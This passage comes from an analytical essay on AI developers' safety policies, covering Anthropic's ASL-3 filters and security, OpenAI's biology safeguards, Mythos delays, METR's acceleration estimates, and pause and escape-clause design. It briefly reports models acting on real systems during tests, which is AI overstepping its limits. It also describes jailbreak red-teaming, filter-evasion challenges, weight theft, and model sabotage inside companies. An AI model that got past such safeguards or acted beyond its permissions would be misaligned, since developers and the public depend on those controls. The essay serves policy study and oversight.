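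Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives the results of automated tests on the version that was nearly ready for release:

| What Anthropic tested | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge | 64.6% |
| VCT, a test of practical virology | 72.3% |
| Requests from Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack | 100% |
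| 10,000 versions of 25 harmful biology questions, disguised with known tricks | 99.7% |
| Attacks that had extracted at least half of the harmful detail from an early version | 98.3% |

The two lowest figures are less worrying than they look, because both public tests leave out the most dangerous questions and Anthropic did not expect to block everything in them. The two figures just below 100% show only that the filters stop known attacks, and a serious attacker would look for a new one.

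In a public challenge, Anthropic asked participants to get past its filters and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, four managed all eight. Those four each took at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. On seven of the eight questions, the answers that passed contained less detail on average than those of an unrestricted model. This may be partly because participants moved on as soon as an answer was good enough to pass.

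But the challenge tested different filters from the ones Anthropic released. The released filters were smaller and were meant to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat, as Anthropic itself warned. Anthropic also had people attack the newer filters before launch, when they were guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. This and other testing found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had found remedies for them. Testing the new filters on the old model was sensible because Anthropic could find weaknesses while a successful attack would still do little harm.

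Anthropic also measured how quickly it could repair a weakness. It took about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks, trained new filters on variations of the older half, and tested them on the newer half. The success rate of the attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The new filters also wrongly blocked 21.5% of one set of difficult but harmless biology questions, up from 17.9%.

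Anthropic expected an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to exist on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. Anyone who searched for one could then get past the filters on up to 36 to 73 days a year. If Anthropic is right that an attacker needs help for weeks or months, repeated interruptions would still be a serious obstacle. If a few good sessions are enough to produce a workable plan, interruptions would be a much smaller obstacle, and Anthropic acknowledged that it was less sure of its protection in that case.

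### What the measures cost and whether the policy produced them

Anthropic reported only a "moderate" increase in the computing needed to run its models. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* gives outside estimates ranging from about 1% to 10%. Security and related work occupied 5.2% of employees, near the bottom of the 5–10% range the policy had anticipated. Some biologists had harmless requests blocked, although customers with a legitimate need could apply for an exemption. In February 2026 Anthropic judged the overall cost to the company reasonable.

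Karnofsky says researchers prioritized the filters largely because of the policy, which he credits with making Anthropic's models so resistant to jailbreaks. He says the published report also had a lasting effect, because staff who wanted to weaken a safeguard knew the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without a policy, and Karnofsky was judging work he took part in. His account is still plausible, partly because he admits he was unsure whether this protection was worth all the effort put into it. The policy may have helped Anthropic complete difficult work without helping it choose which work to do.

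The filters covered customers in time but outside contractors almost a year late, a delay that the launch date alone does not show. Anthropic disclosed this gap in coverage in August 2026.

### The security standard changed eight days earlier

Anthropic also announced more than 100 new security controls in May 2025, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. If the weights filled 1,000 gigabytes and only 10 gigabytes a day could leave without raising an alarm, a thief who had broken in would need 100 days to copy them unnoticed. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected them to become low enough to slow theft in this way "over time", so the control was running at launch but not yet fully effective.

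The activation report contains much less information about how well the security controls worked than the safeguards report does about the filters. It mentions simulated attacks and outside audits but gives neither their results nor the date the controls took effect. Anthropic says Opus 4 was trained on web pages as recent as March 2025. The model's weights existed before the announcement on 22 May, so outsiders cannot tell whether the controls were working in time to protect them.

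Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard eight days before the launch. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new version excluded every insider who had access, or could request temporary access, to systems that process the weights.

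Anthropic described the change as minor on its website. The company argued that the danger from novices making weapons depends on large numbers of people having an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. The few employees who might be able to steal the weights would therefore add little to the risk. For models that could automate a junior researcher's work, Anthropic thought the main danger was sabotage by the model inside the company, which does not require theft.

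Critics thought the company had weakened its requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. One critic argued that a large share of technical staff might count as insiders under the new wording. The same critic said that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot defend against its own employees may not be able to defend against criminals either. The critic added that a model that can do a junior researcher's work would be valuable to a thief who wanted to speed up AI research elsewhere.

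Anthropic's argument about biological weapons is reasonable, but it underestimates the harm a single theft could do. One insider could pass the weights to someone who releases them publicly, and the filters would then offer no protection. In its safeguards report, Anthropic calls this unlikely, partly because the weights are hard to steal, but that depends on the security standard the company had just narrowed. The argument about junior researchers is even weaker, because sabotage and theft can both be dangerous.

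Anthropic had dropped another promise in March. Version 2.1 of its policy replaced the 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 in advance with a general commitment to review all thresholds whenever the company upgrades its safeguards, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not arrive in distinct levels. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* drew attention to the change after Opus 4 came out. Obsolete later added that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy linked from its website, although the site's list of versions did not highlight it.

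### Telling a raised measure from a lowered standard

A company has raised a measure if an attack that would have worked last month now fails, and it has lowered a standard if its policy now allows a weakness that it prohibited last month. A company can do both in the same week, so a reader can check the measures in place on the day of the announcement against the older wording. If the measures fall short of that wording, the company complied only because it changed the rule; otherwise, the new wording made no practical difference to compliance.

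Anthropic's filters pass this test, because the standard for misuse stayed the same between versions 2.1 and 2.2 while the protection against jailbreaks improved. Its security probably fails, because the older wording would have required Anthropic to stop an ordinary engineer with authorised access who acted alone. *Activating ASL3 protections* lists protection against "more sophisticated insider threats" among the things the company still had to improve, and Karnofsky has since said that stopping such employees was unrealistic in the time available.

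Anthropic may never have broken its policy. The older standard applied only until the company could no longer rule out that a model needed ASL-3, and temporary restrictions could have covered the days before 14 May. The critic who raised the question of compliance also allowed for this. But outsiders could not check and had to trust the company.

Neither of the reasons Anthropic gave for excluding insiders refers to anything learned that spring. The company could have given the same reasons in October 2024, when it rewrote the standard and specified which attackers it covered. The exclusion would be much easier to accept as a correction if Anthropic had made it then, long before it needed the benefit.

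Larkfield, the invented developer, does not yet log what contractors do with its model. Suppose its policy requires complete logging by 1 June. In May it improves the logs for employees, amends the policy to cover "employees" instead of "all users", and announces on 1 June that it complies. The logs for employees really are better, and the contractors are as invisible as before. An honest announcement would say:

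> Our logs now cover all use by employees, but not use by contractors. Until 20 May, our policy required us to log both. We changed that requirement because we could not meet it in time, and we expect to log contractors' use from September.

### OpenAI's biology safeguards, June and July 2025

OpenAI gave public notice before it applied its stronger measures. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), dated 18 June, said the company was adding safeguards as its models became more capable in biology, and announced a July meeting on biological defence. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported the warning and quoted a standard of "near perfection" for systems that detect misuse, with people able to catch quickly whatever the automated systems miss.

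On 17 July 2025, OpenAI published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, which describes a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. ChatGPT Agent could carry out multi-step research, operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, and described the decision as precautionary.

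Like Anthropic two months earlier, OpenAI applied the stronger measures because it was uncertain whether its model had reached the capability threshold. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested the model, and that OpenAI offered rewards for finding weaknesses in its biological safeguards.

Whether the measures were early depends on which model is used for comparison. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, found that ChatGPT Agent performed about as well on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had released in April. It also noted that OpenAI was for the first time relying on its safeguards, not just a lack of dangerous abilities, to argue that a model was safe.

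If o3 and ChatGPT Agent had similar abilities, the same caution would have justified the same safeguards for o3, and they came three months late. A critic of Anthropic had similarly argued in May that o3 was about as likely as Opus 4 to be dangerous in this way and had much weaker protections. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT Agent had tools that made its knowledge easier to use, or that the company's understanding of the risk had improved. Either could be true, but when a company calls a measure precautionary, readers should compare the new model's scores with those of the models already on sale.

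OpenAI later treated gpt-5-thinking the same way, classing it as High in biology and chemistry in the *GPT-5* system card. Once the safeguards existed, OpenAI could apply them to another model without first determining how dangerous that model was.

### Anthropic's Mythos models, 2026

In 2025 both companies announced their stronger measures together with the model. In 2026 Anthropic went further and, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, withheld its Mythos-class models from general access until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. The company had published a risk report on one of them, Mythos Preview, in April, so the delay lasted at least about two months.

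Filters against cyberattacks are harder to design than filters against biological weapons. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to spread a pathogen, but a security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in the same program. Anthropic handles this with a safety margin, so its filters block clearly harmful requests and also some harmless or low-risk ones that resemble them. A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. Anthropic set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5, another 2026 model, than for earlier models.

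Anthropic's policy had no capability threshold for cyberattacks, so it did not require the company to delay the Mythos models on those grounds. In 2025 the company had listed cyber operations as an ability that needed investigation. It said that the right threshold and safeguards were unclear, and that stricter measures might prove unnecessary if defenders benefited from the same ability. It promised only to assess the risk and to consider "tiered access controls or phased deployments". The 2026 versions of the policy have no threshold for cyberattacks either.

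So a developer can take a serious precaution without a formal threshold, and a rigid list of thresholds might even have drawn attention away from a danger that was not on it. But Anthropic could have released the models in April without breaking any stated limit. Nobody outside the company could say what result had triggered the delay, or what the safeguards had to achieve before it ended. Even if Amodei's account is entirely accurate, a competitor with the same policy could have decided not to delay.

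A published threshold would have made the decision easier to judge. Larkfield might write:

> We will not offer a model to the public if it can break into 3 of our 10 test networks without expert help. We will lift this restriction when two outside teams have each spent 200 hours trying to use the model for such an attack with our filters in place, and both have failed.

Readers would then know when the delay should start and end, although they would still depend on Larkfield to report the results. A threshold does not prevent every dispute. OpenAI's framework does cover cyberattacks, and outsiders have still disputed whether the company followed it, but they could point to the rule they thought it had broken.

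Google DeepMind has a capability threshold for cyberattacks, and its alert came at least one model version before that threshold. This is evidence of early detection, but Google would also need to give the date on which a stronger safeguard took effect to show that it applied protection early.

Withholding a model from the public does not reduce dangers inside the company. Thieves could have stolen the Mythos weights as easily in April as in June, and the models could cause harm through their behaviour before any customer had access. In incidents that began in April, Anthropic's models acted on real systems during tests. Filters on customers' requests would not have stopped these incidents.

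### The dates side by side

Where a company has given no exact date, the table shows the latest date that fits what it has published.

| Case | Measure promised | Measure working | Model in internal use | Model released | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, Claude Opus 4 | September 2023 | 22 May 2025 for customers; April 2026 for contractors | By 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Yes for customers, no for contractors |
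| Anthropic's ASL-3 security, Claude Opus 4 | September 2023; standard narrowed on 14 May 2025 | By 22 May 2025, with some controls still preliminary | By 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Unknown, because the weights existed before the announcement |
| OpenAI's safeguards for High capability in biology, ChatGPT Agent | December 2023, in general terms; specific notice on 18 June 2025 | By 17 July 2025 | By 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | Yes for this model's users; arguably three months late for o3 |
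| Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks, Mythos-class models | No binding promise | June 2026, by Amodei's account | By April 2026 | June 2026, for general access | Yes for the general public; they did not cover theft or the models' own actions inside the company |

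## The first threshold declared met on the basis of forecasts

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based the finding on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, and did not claim that any current model had met the threshold. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had applied stronger measures because they were unsure about models they had already trained. A forecast can leave more time to get protective measures working, but in this case Anthropic's progress may have accelerated before the finding.

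The finding was based on the policy's test for a doubling in the speed of AI progress, not on its other test of whether models could replace all of the company's researchers.

### The August estimate

Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report on 14 August and assessed its models as of 15 July. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the public version of the report, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but less than twice as fast. It still rated the risk from automated research as "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* judged that Anthropic was less confident in that rating than before, and noted that its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests to measure.

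The unredacted version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible" that the true figure exceeded 2. Using numbers from the unredacted version, METR calculated that one leading indicator, a measure that should show acceleration before finished models do, implied a factor of 1.97.

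"Less than 2" could mean 1.97, which would leave the company almost no time before it reached the threshold of 2, or 1.1, which might leave it plenty. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its review of 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

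### METR's estimate for October

METR published a longer study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

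Most of the METR team concluded that, on well-specified tasks (those with gradable results), Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

| METR's estimate | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
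|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Index scores, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The lower figure in the last row has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to tests than competitors' models. The other methods in the third row mostly fit the data about as well as the main one, so the index alone cannot show that progress has doubled.

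METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration and that other factors, such as hiring, explained the rest. The cause matters because the policy requires progress to be twice as fast as it would have been without much help from AI, as well as twice as fast as the earlier record.

If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before. The actual speed is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7 times the speed without AI, which is below the threshold. If progress has instead tripled in speed, the same calculation gives 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1, which is above the threshold. METR considered both speeds possible.

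People can therefore read the same study differently. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's public report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report.

### Three versions of the prospectus

Anthropic announced its finding in the documents for its sale of shares to the public. It filed the first version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it twice in the next fifteen days. Zinner compared what the three versions told investors about the acceleration:

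| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold; it had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected models and its overall rate of progress |

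The last version kept the admission about the past but dropped the sentence about current models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so someone who followed only the policy could easily have missed the finding.

A day before the last filing, Anthropic published the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain, and the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. METR (2026) had reached a similar view in September after testing an early version. It found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

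The system card and the filing are consistent because the card covers one model, while the filing covers the speed at which one model follows another. A company could double that speed with models that still need people to direct them.

A share prospectus is an awkward place for such a finding because a company can face legal trouble for leaving out a serious risk, but also benefits if investors believe its research is speeding up. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a similar warning from TechCrunch about the 2 November version. In the filing, Anthropic did not identify the future models, say how much acceleration it expected, or give a date.

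### Why it matters that the policy counts expectations

Anthropic's policy counts a doubling that the company can "observe or expect". If it counted only an observed doubling, the company would recognize it late, because test scores measure finished models, and the research behind those models was done earlier.

Suppose a company's research doubles in speed on 1 January. It finishes a new model every three months, and each model uses only the research that was ready when its three months of training began. The model finished at the end of March uses none of the faster research, so the first model to benefit is the one finished at the end of June. If the company wants three such models before it trusts the trend, it has to wait until the end of December. By then it has done research that would have taken two years at the old speed.

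Outsiders wait even longer, because they see only the models that a company releases. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 times in an earlier system card to about 1.9 times once METR included recent internal models. With only the public models, a reader could still argue that one model was a one-time jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

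Forecasts can be badly wrong. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The policy also sets no limit on how far ahead Anthropic may look, so a company that expects its research to double in speed in ten years would arguably meet the threshold today. A company that wanted to delay the finding could wait until it was almost certain of the doubling.

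A better rule would tie the forecast to the time that the measures take to build. Larkfield, the invented developer, needs 14 months for its slowest measure, so it could write:

> We will treat the threshold as met when we think there is at least a one-in-four chance of reaching it within the next 16 months.

The extra two months are a margin for delays, and the low probability errs on the side of starting too early.

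Forecasts are also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. According to Zinner, the redacted material included forecasts of how future models would perform. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

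The commercial reason for the redactions is plausible, and publishing a method for faster research could increase the danger. But Anthropic could have published a date and a range for the expected acceleration without revealing the method. Readers could then have compared the forecast with later results.

Anthropic made this finding even though critics might have expected it to be against the company's interest. But version 3.4 no longer attaches an automatic pause to the threshold when measures are not ready, so such findings are easier to make and have fewer consequences. They are probably more honest as a result.

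### The measures on 10 November

Anthropic lists five measures it plans to take at this threshold regardless of what its competitors do. It sets goals for some of them in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public plan for improving its protective measures.

| Measure in version 3.4 | In place on 10 November? |
|---|---|
| Complete significant "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers | Not shown. Anthropic had launched projects by April |
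| Log all critical AI development and use AI to check the logs for threats | Partly. At the end of August, monitoring covered "most other forms" of internal use of leading models as agents |
| Assess alignment systematically, and test the assessment methods themselves | Partly. Anthropic assessed its main models, but in February it had not evaluated fine-tuned versions; its full standard was not shown to be met |
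| Find weaknesses in its misuse filters better than outside participants in its reward programmes do | Yes, for filters against biological weapons, by Anthropic's own assessment; completed on 6 October |
| Publish Risk Reports on the status of these measures, with outside review | Partly. METR had reviewed two sections of the August report, which covered the situation in July |

The one completed measure was finished almost three months before its target date of 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system that searches for ways around its filters. It then compared the system's findings with those of outsiders who, between 20 April and 11 September, had attacked its biological weapons filters for rewards. Anthropic had set this goal in February and was only moderately confident of meeting it.

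This is a good example of a measure taken early, but it addresses a small part of the danger at this threshold, because filters do not prevent theft of the weights or sabotage by a model inside the company.

The outside reviews also varied in depth. METR's study of acceleration drew on eleven weeks of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section on misaligned models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither.

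Whether the measures were in time depends on which models they were supposed to cover. If models already in use had doubled the pace of research by October, as they may have according to METR's central estimate, the logging and alignment checks should have been complete before employees started using those models. Both were still partial, so Anthropic would have been late. If the doubling depends on a model not yet trained, Anthropic could still finish both in time.

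### What the finding triggers

Several of the policy's rules apply to particular models, which limits what the finding triggers. For example, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company concludes has crossed this threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that it had met the threshold as a company, but did not name a model that had crossed it. On a literal reading, the finding therefore did not make this review compulsory, although the company's plan for the threshold includes outside review.

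A forecast about future models also does not start the 30-day deadline for analysing a riskier model in internal use. It can matter for Anthropic's remaining promise to delay development, which covers models that the company "will imminently develop", but only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model.

The firmest deadline is for the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last. In it, the company will have to discuss whether it has crossed the threshold and whether its measures meet the standard it recommends for the industry. In the November filing, it said only that it was still evaluating the implications and that more reports would follow.

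### The delay announced on 30 November

Twenty days after the finding, Amodei published an essay on slowing AI development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as the second part of an essay from September. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve security, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026).

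Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose that day on the news.

The training delay best fits the condition that protective measures come in time, because nobody can steal weights that do not exist yet. Six weeks may be enough to finish particular controls, but it is very unlikely to be enough for protection against states, which Karnofsky had doubted Anthropic could achieve even in two years. The delay does not affect the models that employees already use for research, and the pause on releases protects only people outside the company.

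When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, version 3.4 was still the current policy. That version sets no date by which the measures for this threshold must work, and leaves target dates to the Roadmap.

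## What to do when the stronger measures cannot be ready

A developer whose protective measures will be late can pause, restrict the use of the model, invoke an escape clause, or rewrite its policy. Larkfield, the invented developer, would need to pause for about four months to finish its security. Anthropic's problem was harder, because Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights against states in the time he expected to have.

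### Pausing and restricting

A pause works whichever measure is late, but it is usually the most disruptive choice. Restrictions are less disruptive, and the right one depends on what is missing. A developer without working misuse filters can withhold the model from the public. If its logs are incomplete, it can limit access to a few supervised employees. If it lacks alignment evidence, it can keep the model away from work where sabotage would matter, such as reviewing code.

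A developer has fewer options when security is late, because a thief can steal a model's weights even if nobody is using the model. METR discussed this problem for models that could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles. If such a model appeared before security was strong enough, its developer might have to confine it to extremely secure settings, stop further development, or both.

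A developer also has to prepare for pauses and restrictions. For example, a company that guarantees its customers access to its newest model may be unable to withdraw that model without breaking contracts. In his two-part commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz wanted developers to commit firmly to keeping the physical ability to pause or restrict a model.

### Escape clauses

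METR proposed its escape clause because cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones carried on as fast as they could. The companies later included similar clauses in their own policies, with different conditions.

| Clause | When the developer may relax its measures | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Other developers' scaling poses an unacceptable risk, and it has exhausted other ways to prevent this | Tell employees, the board and state authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe; keep working with authorities on limits for everyone, itself included |
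| Anthropic's first version, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose reckless scaling will soon cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic's second version, 2024 | Another developer has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent measures | Acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government |
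| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Another developer has a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards | Confirm this rigorously, judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer |

Google's 2026 framework needs no emergency at all, since the company may treat security that matches its competitors' as adequate.

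Anthropic made its clause much easier to use in the second version. Williams and Freund note that the first version referred only narrowly to competitors, while the second applied whenever a competitor fell short of Anthropic's standard. OpenAI's last condition helps prevent a downward spiral, because two companies that must each stay stricter than the other can't take turns citing each other as a reason to relax. But a single reckless developer could still lead all the others to relax their standards to just above its own.

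METR's clause has a different weakness. It requires the developer to declare that there are immediate catastrophic risks, including from its own systems. Karnofsky, who helped METR with the framing and language of its proposal, later thought this wording was based on an overestimate of how much tests would reveal, and he would now tone it down. A developer with ambiguous results cannot honestly declare either that its models are safe or that there is an immediate danger.

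### Why a promise to stop is hard to keep

A developer usually promises to stop before it has much to lose by stopping, which makes the promise harder to keep later. In 2023, Anthropic lost nothing by promising to pause at some future level of capability. By the third quarter of 2026, it had billions of dollars in revenue and competitors ready to take its customers.

Economists call this kind of problem time inconsistency. A plan is best when someone makes it but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the classic account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it says it will not pay for flood defences there. People expect the government to protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and the government pays for the defences.

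The government in this example means well throughout, but its promise fails because everyone can predict what it will do later. Similarly, if a developer's employees expect the company to change its policy rather than stop, they have less reason to finish the security measures on time.

A developer that weighs only its own interests and values will stop if

> *S* + *P* > *C*

where *S* is the value it places on the safety benefit of stopping, *P* is the penalty for breaking its word, and *C* is the cost of stopping. The penalty includes lost trust, resignations and bad publicity. Suppose that Larkfield faces these amounts, in millions of dollars:

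| Situation | *S* | *P* | *C* | What Larkfield does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It makes the promise while it is small | 30 | 20 | 20 | Would stop |
| The promise falls due two years later | 30 | 20 | 100 | Continues |
| The same, but there is only a 40% chance that the model is dangerous | 12 | 10 | 100 | Continues |
| The same as the second row, but the security needs one more month instead of four | 30 | 20 | 25 | Stops |
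| The same as the second row, but a law makes competitors stop too | 30 | 20 | 40 | Stops |
| The same as the second row, but Larkfield loses a $60 million deposit if it continues | 30 | 80 | 100 | Stops |

Larkfield cares about safety equally in the first and second rows, and only the cost differs. In the third row, ambiguous tests weaken the promise in two ways: Larkfield expects less benefit from stopping, and outsiders are less sure that it did anything wrong by continuing.

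The last three rows show ways to make the promise easier to keep. A developer can start work early so that any pause is short, support laws that bind its competitors, or arrange to lose something valuable if it breaks its word. Kydland and Prescott suggested another way, which is to make rules slow to change. If new economic rules took effect only after a two-year delay, for example, a government could not abandon a rule just when it became inconvenient.

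### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic never used its escape clause and instead rewrote the policy, giving three reasons. The tests were too ambiguous to make a strong public case that the risk was high. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company could hardly meet the requirements for more capable models alone, since RAND considered its fifth security level impossible at the time. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

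Most importantly, Anthropic dropped the statement that its policy was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Security against states is now a recommendation for the industry rather than one of the company's own commitments. Anthropic also no longer promises to make a written case about misaligned models once a model can do an entry-level researcher's work.

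It kept the ASL-3 measures already in operation, an executive responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its main procedures.

The rewrite added the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Reports, which must address any gap between the company's measures and what it recommends for everyone. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, must approve the report if the company decides to go ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk from others.

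Other additions depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective measures if it has strong evidence of them and can match them at a similar cost. It promises to delay a dangerous model only if it has a clear lead.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the default. Suppose that the ideal security is SL4 and every competitor has SL3. The old policy required Anthropic to have something like SL4 unless it invoked its clause and explained why. The new one requires only ASL-3 measures until competitors improve or Anthropic pulls clearly ahead. Anthropic might end up with the same security under either policy, but under the old one it had to justify the lower level publicly. A promise to match others also has no effect until another company strengthens its security first.

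Karnofsky accepts that these competitive commitments are modest. Anthropic can't easily find out what its competitors' unreleased models can do or how well the competitors protect them. If it promised to pause unless it had evidence that others were being careful, it might have to pause just because it lacked that evidence, even if nobody thought pausing would help.

### Karnofsky's case for the rewrite

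Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year. He says he wanted these policies to make companies work urgently on protective measures, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. A voluntary pause, he says, was never one of his main goals. None of these goals requires an unbreakable promise. He thinks the embarrassment of publicly missing its own safety goal is often enough to make a company do the work.

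Karnofsky thinks the old policy chose its goals in the wrong way, because Anthropic asked what would make the risk low and then promised to do it without asking whether it could. He wants ambitious but achievable targets, such as the filters against biological weapons, and not ones like security against states. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he would do faster by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record.

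He also thinks rigid promises can make a company less safe. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures against theft of the model weights, and he worries that it neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack. If a rule is burdensome and adds little safety, staff may follow its letter and ignore its purpose, and they may turn against safety work in general.

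Karnofsky responds to the obvious objection that Anthropic should have paused anyway. He thinks that in the political climate of early 2026 a pause would have made the company look deluded and helped its competitors raise money and hire staff. He believes some companies close behind would see a pause as an opportunity. He also argues that the leading company can most credibly propose that everyone stop racing, so a company that drops out may lose influence over whether the others slow down.

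He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, which he has described in a private document, but he doesn't trust himself to turn them into a precise rule. This is understandable, but a private document can't reassure anyone outside the company and puts no pressure on it to act.

Karnofsky preferred to change the policy early and explain why, rather than wait until Anthropic needed the escape clause. He thought waiting would leave staff with two incompatible plans, one for what they could achieve and one for what the old policy demanded. He also feared that invoking the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they could abandon their promises once they became inconvenient.

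The November 2026 finding on automated research supports his view that the threat of an automatic pause discouraged such findings. It is weaker evidence that the new goals produce better protection, because most of the planned measures were unfinished.

### The critics' case

Many critics agree that the old promise was unworkable but object to how Anthropic had used it. Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said that Anthropic was aiming for security against state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it failed to achieve this. In 2023 Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused critics of not having read the policy.

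The policy had always allowed revisions, and Hubinger has since replied that he was defending the clarity of the text, not promising that it would never change. That is a fair reading of some of his words, but the people he was arguing with wanted to know whether Anthropic would pause, and his answer gave them good reason to think it would. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

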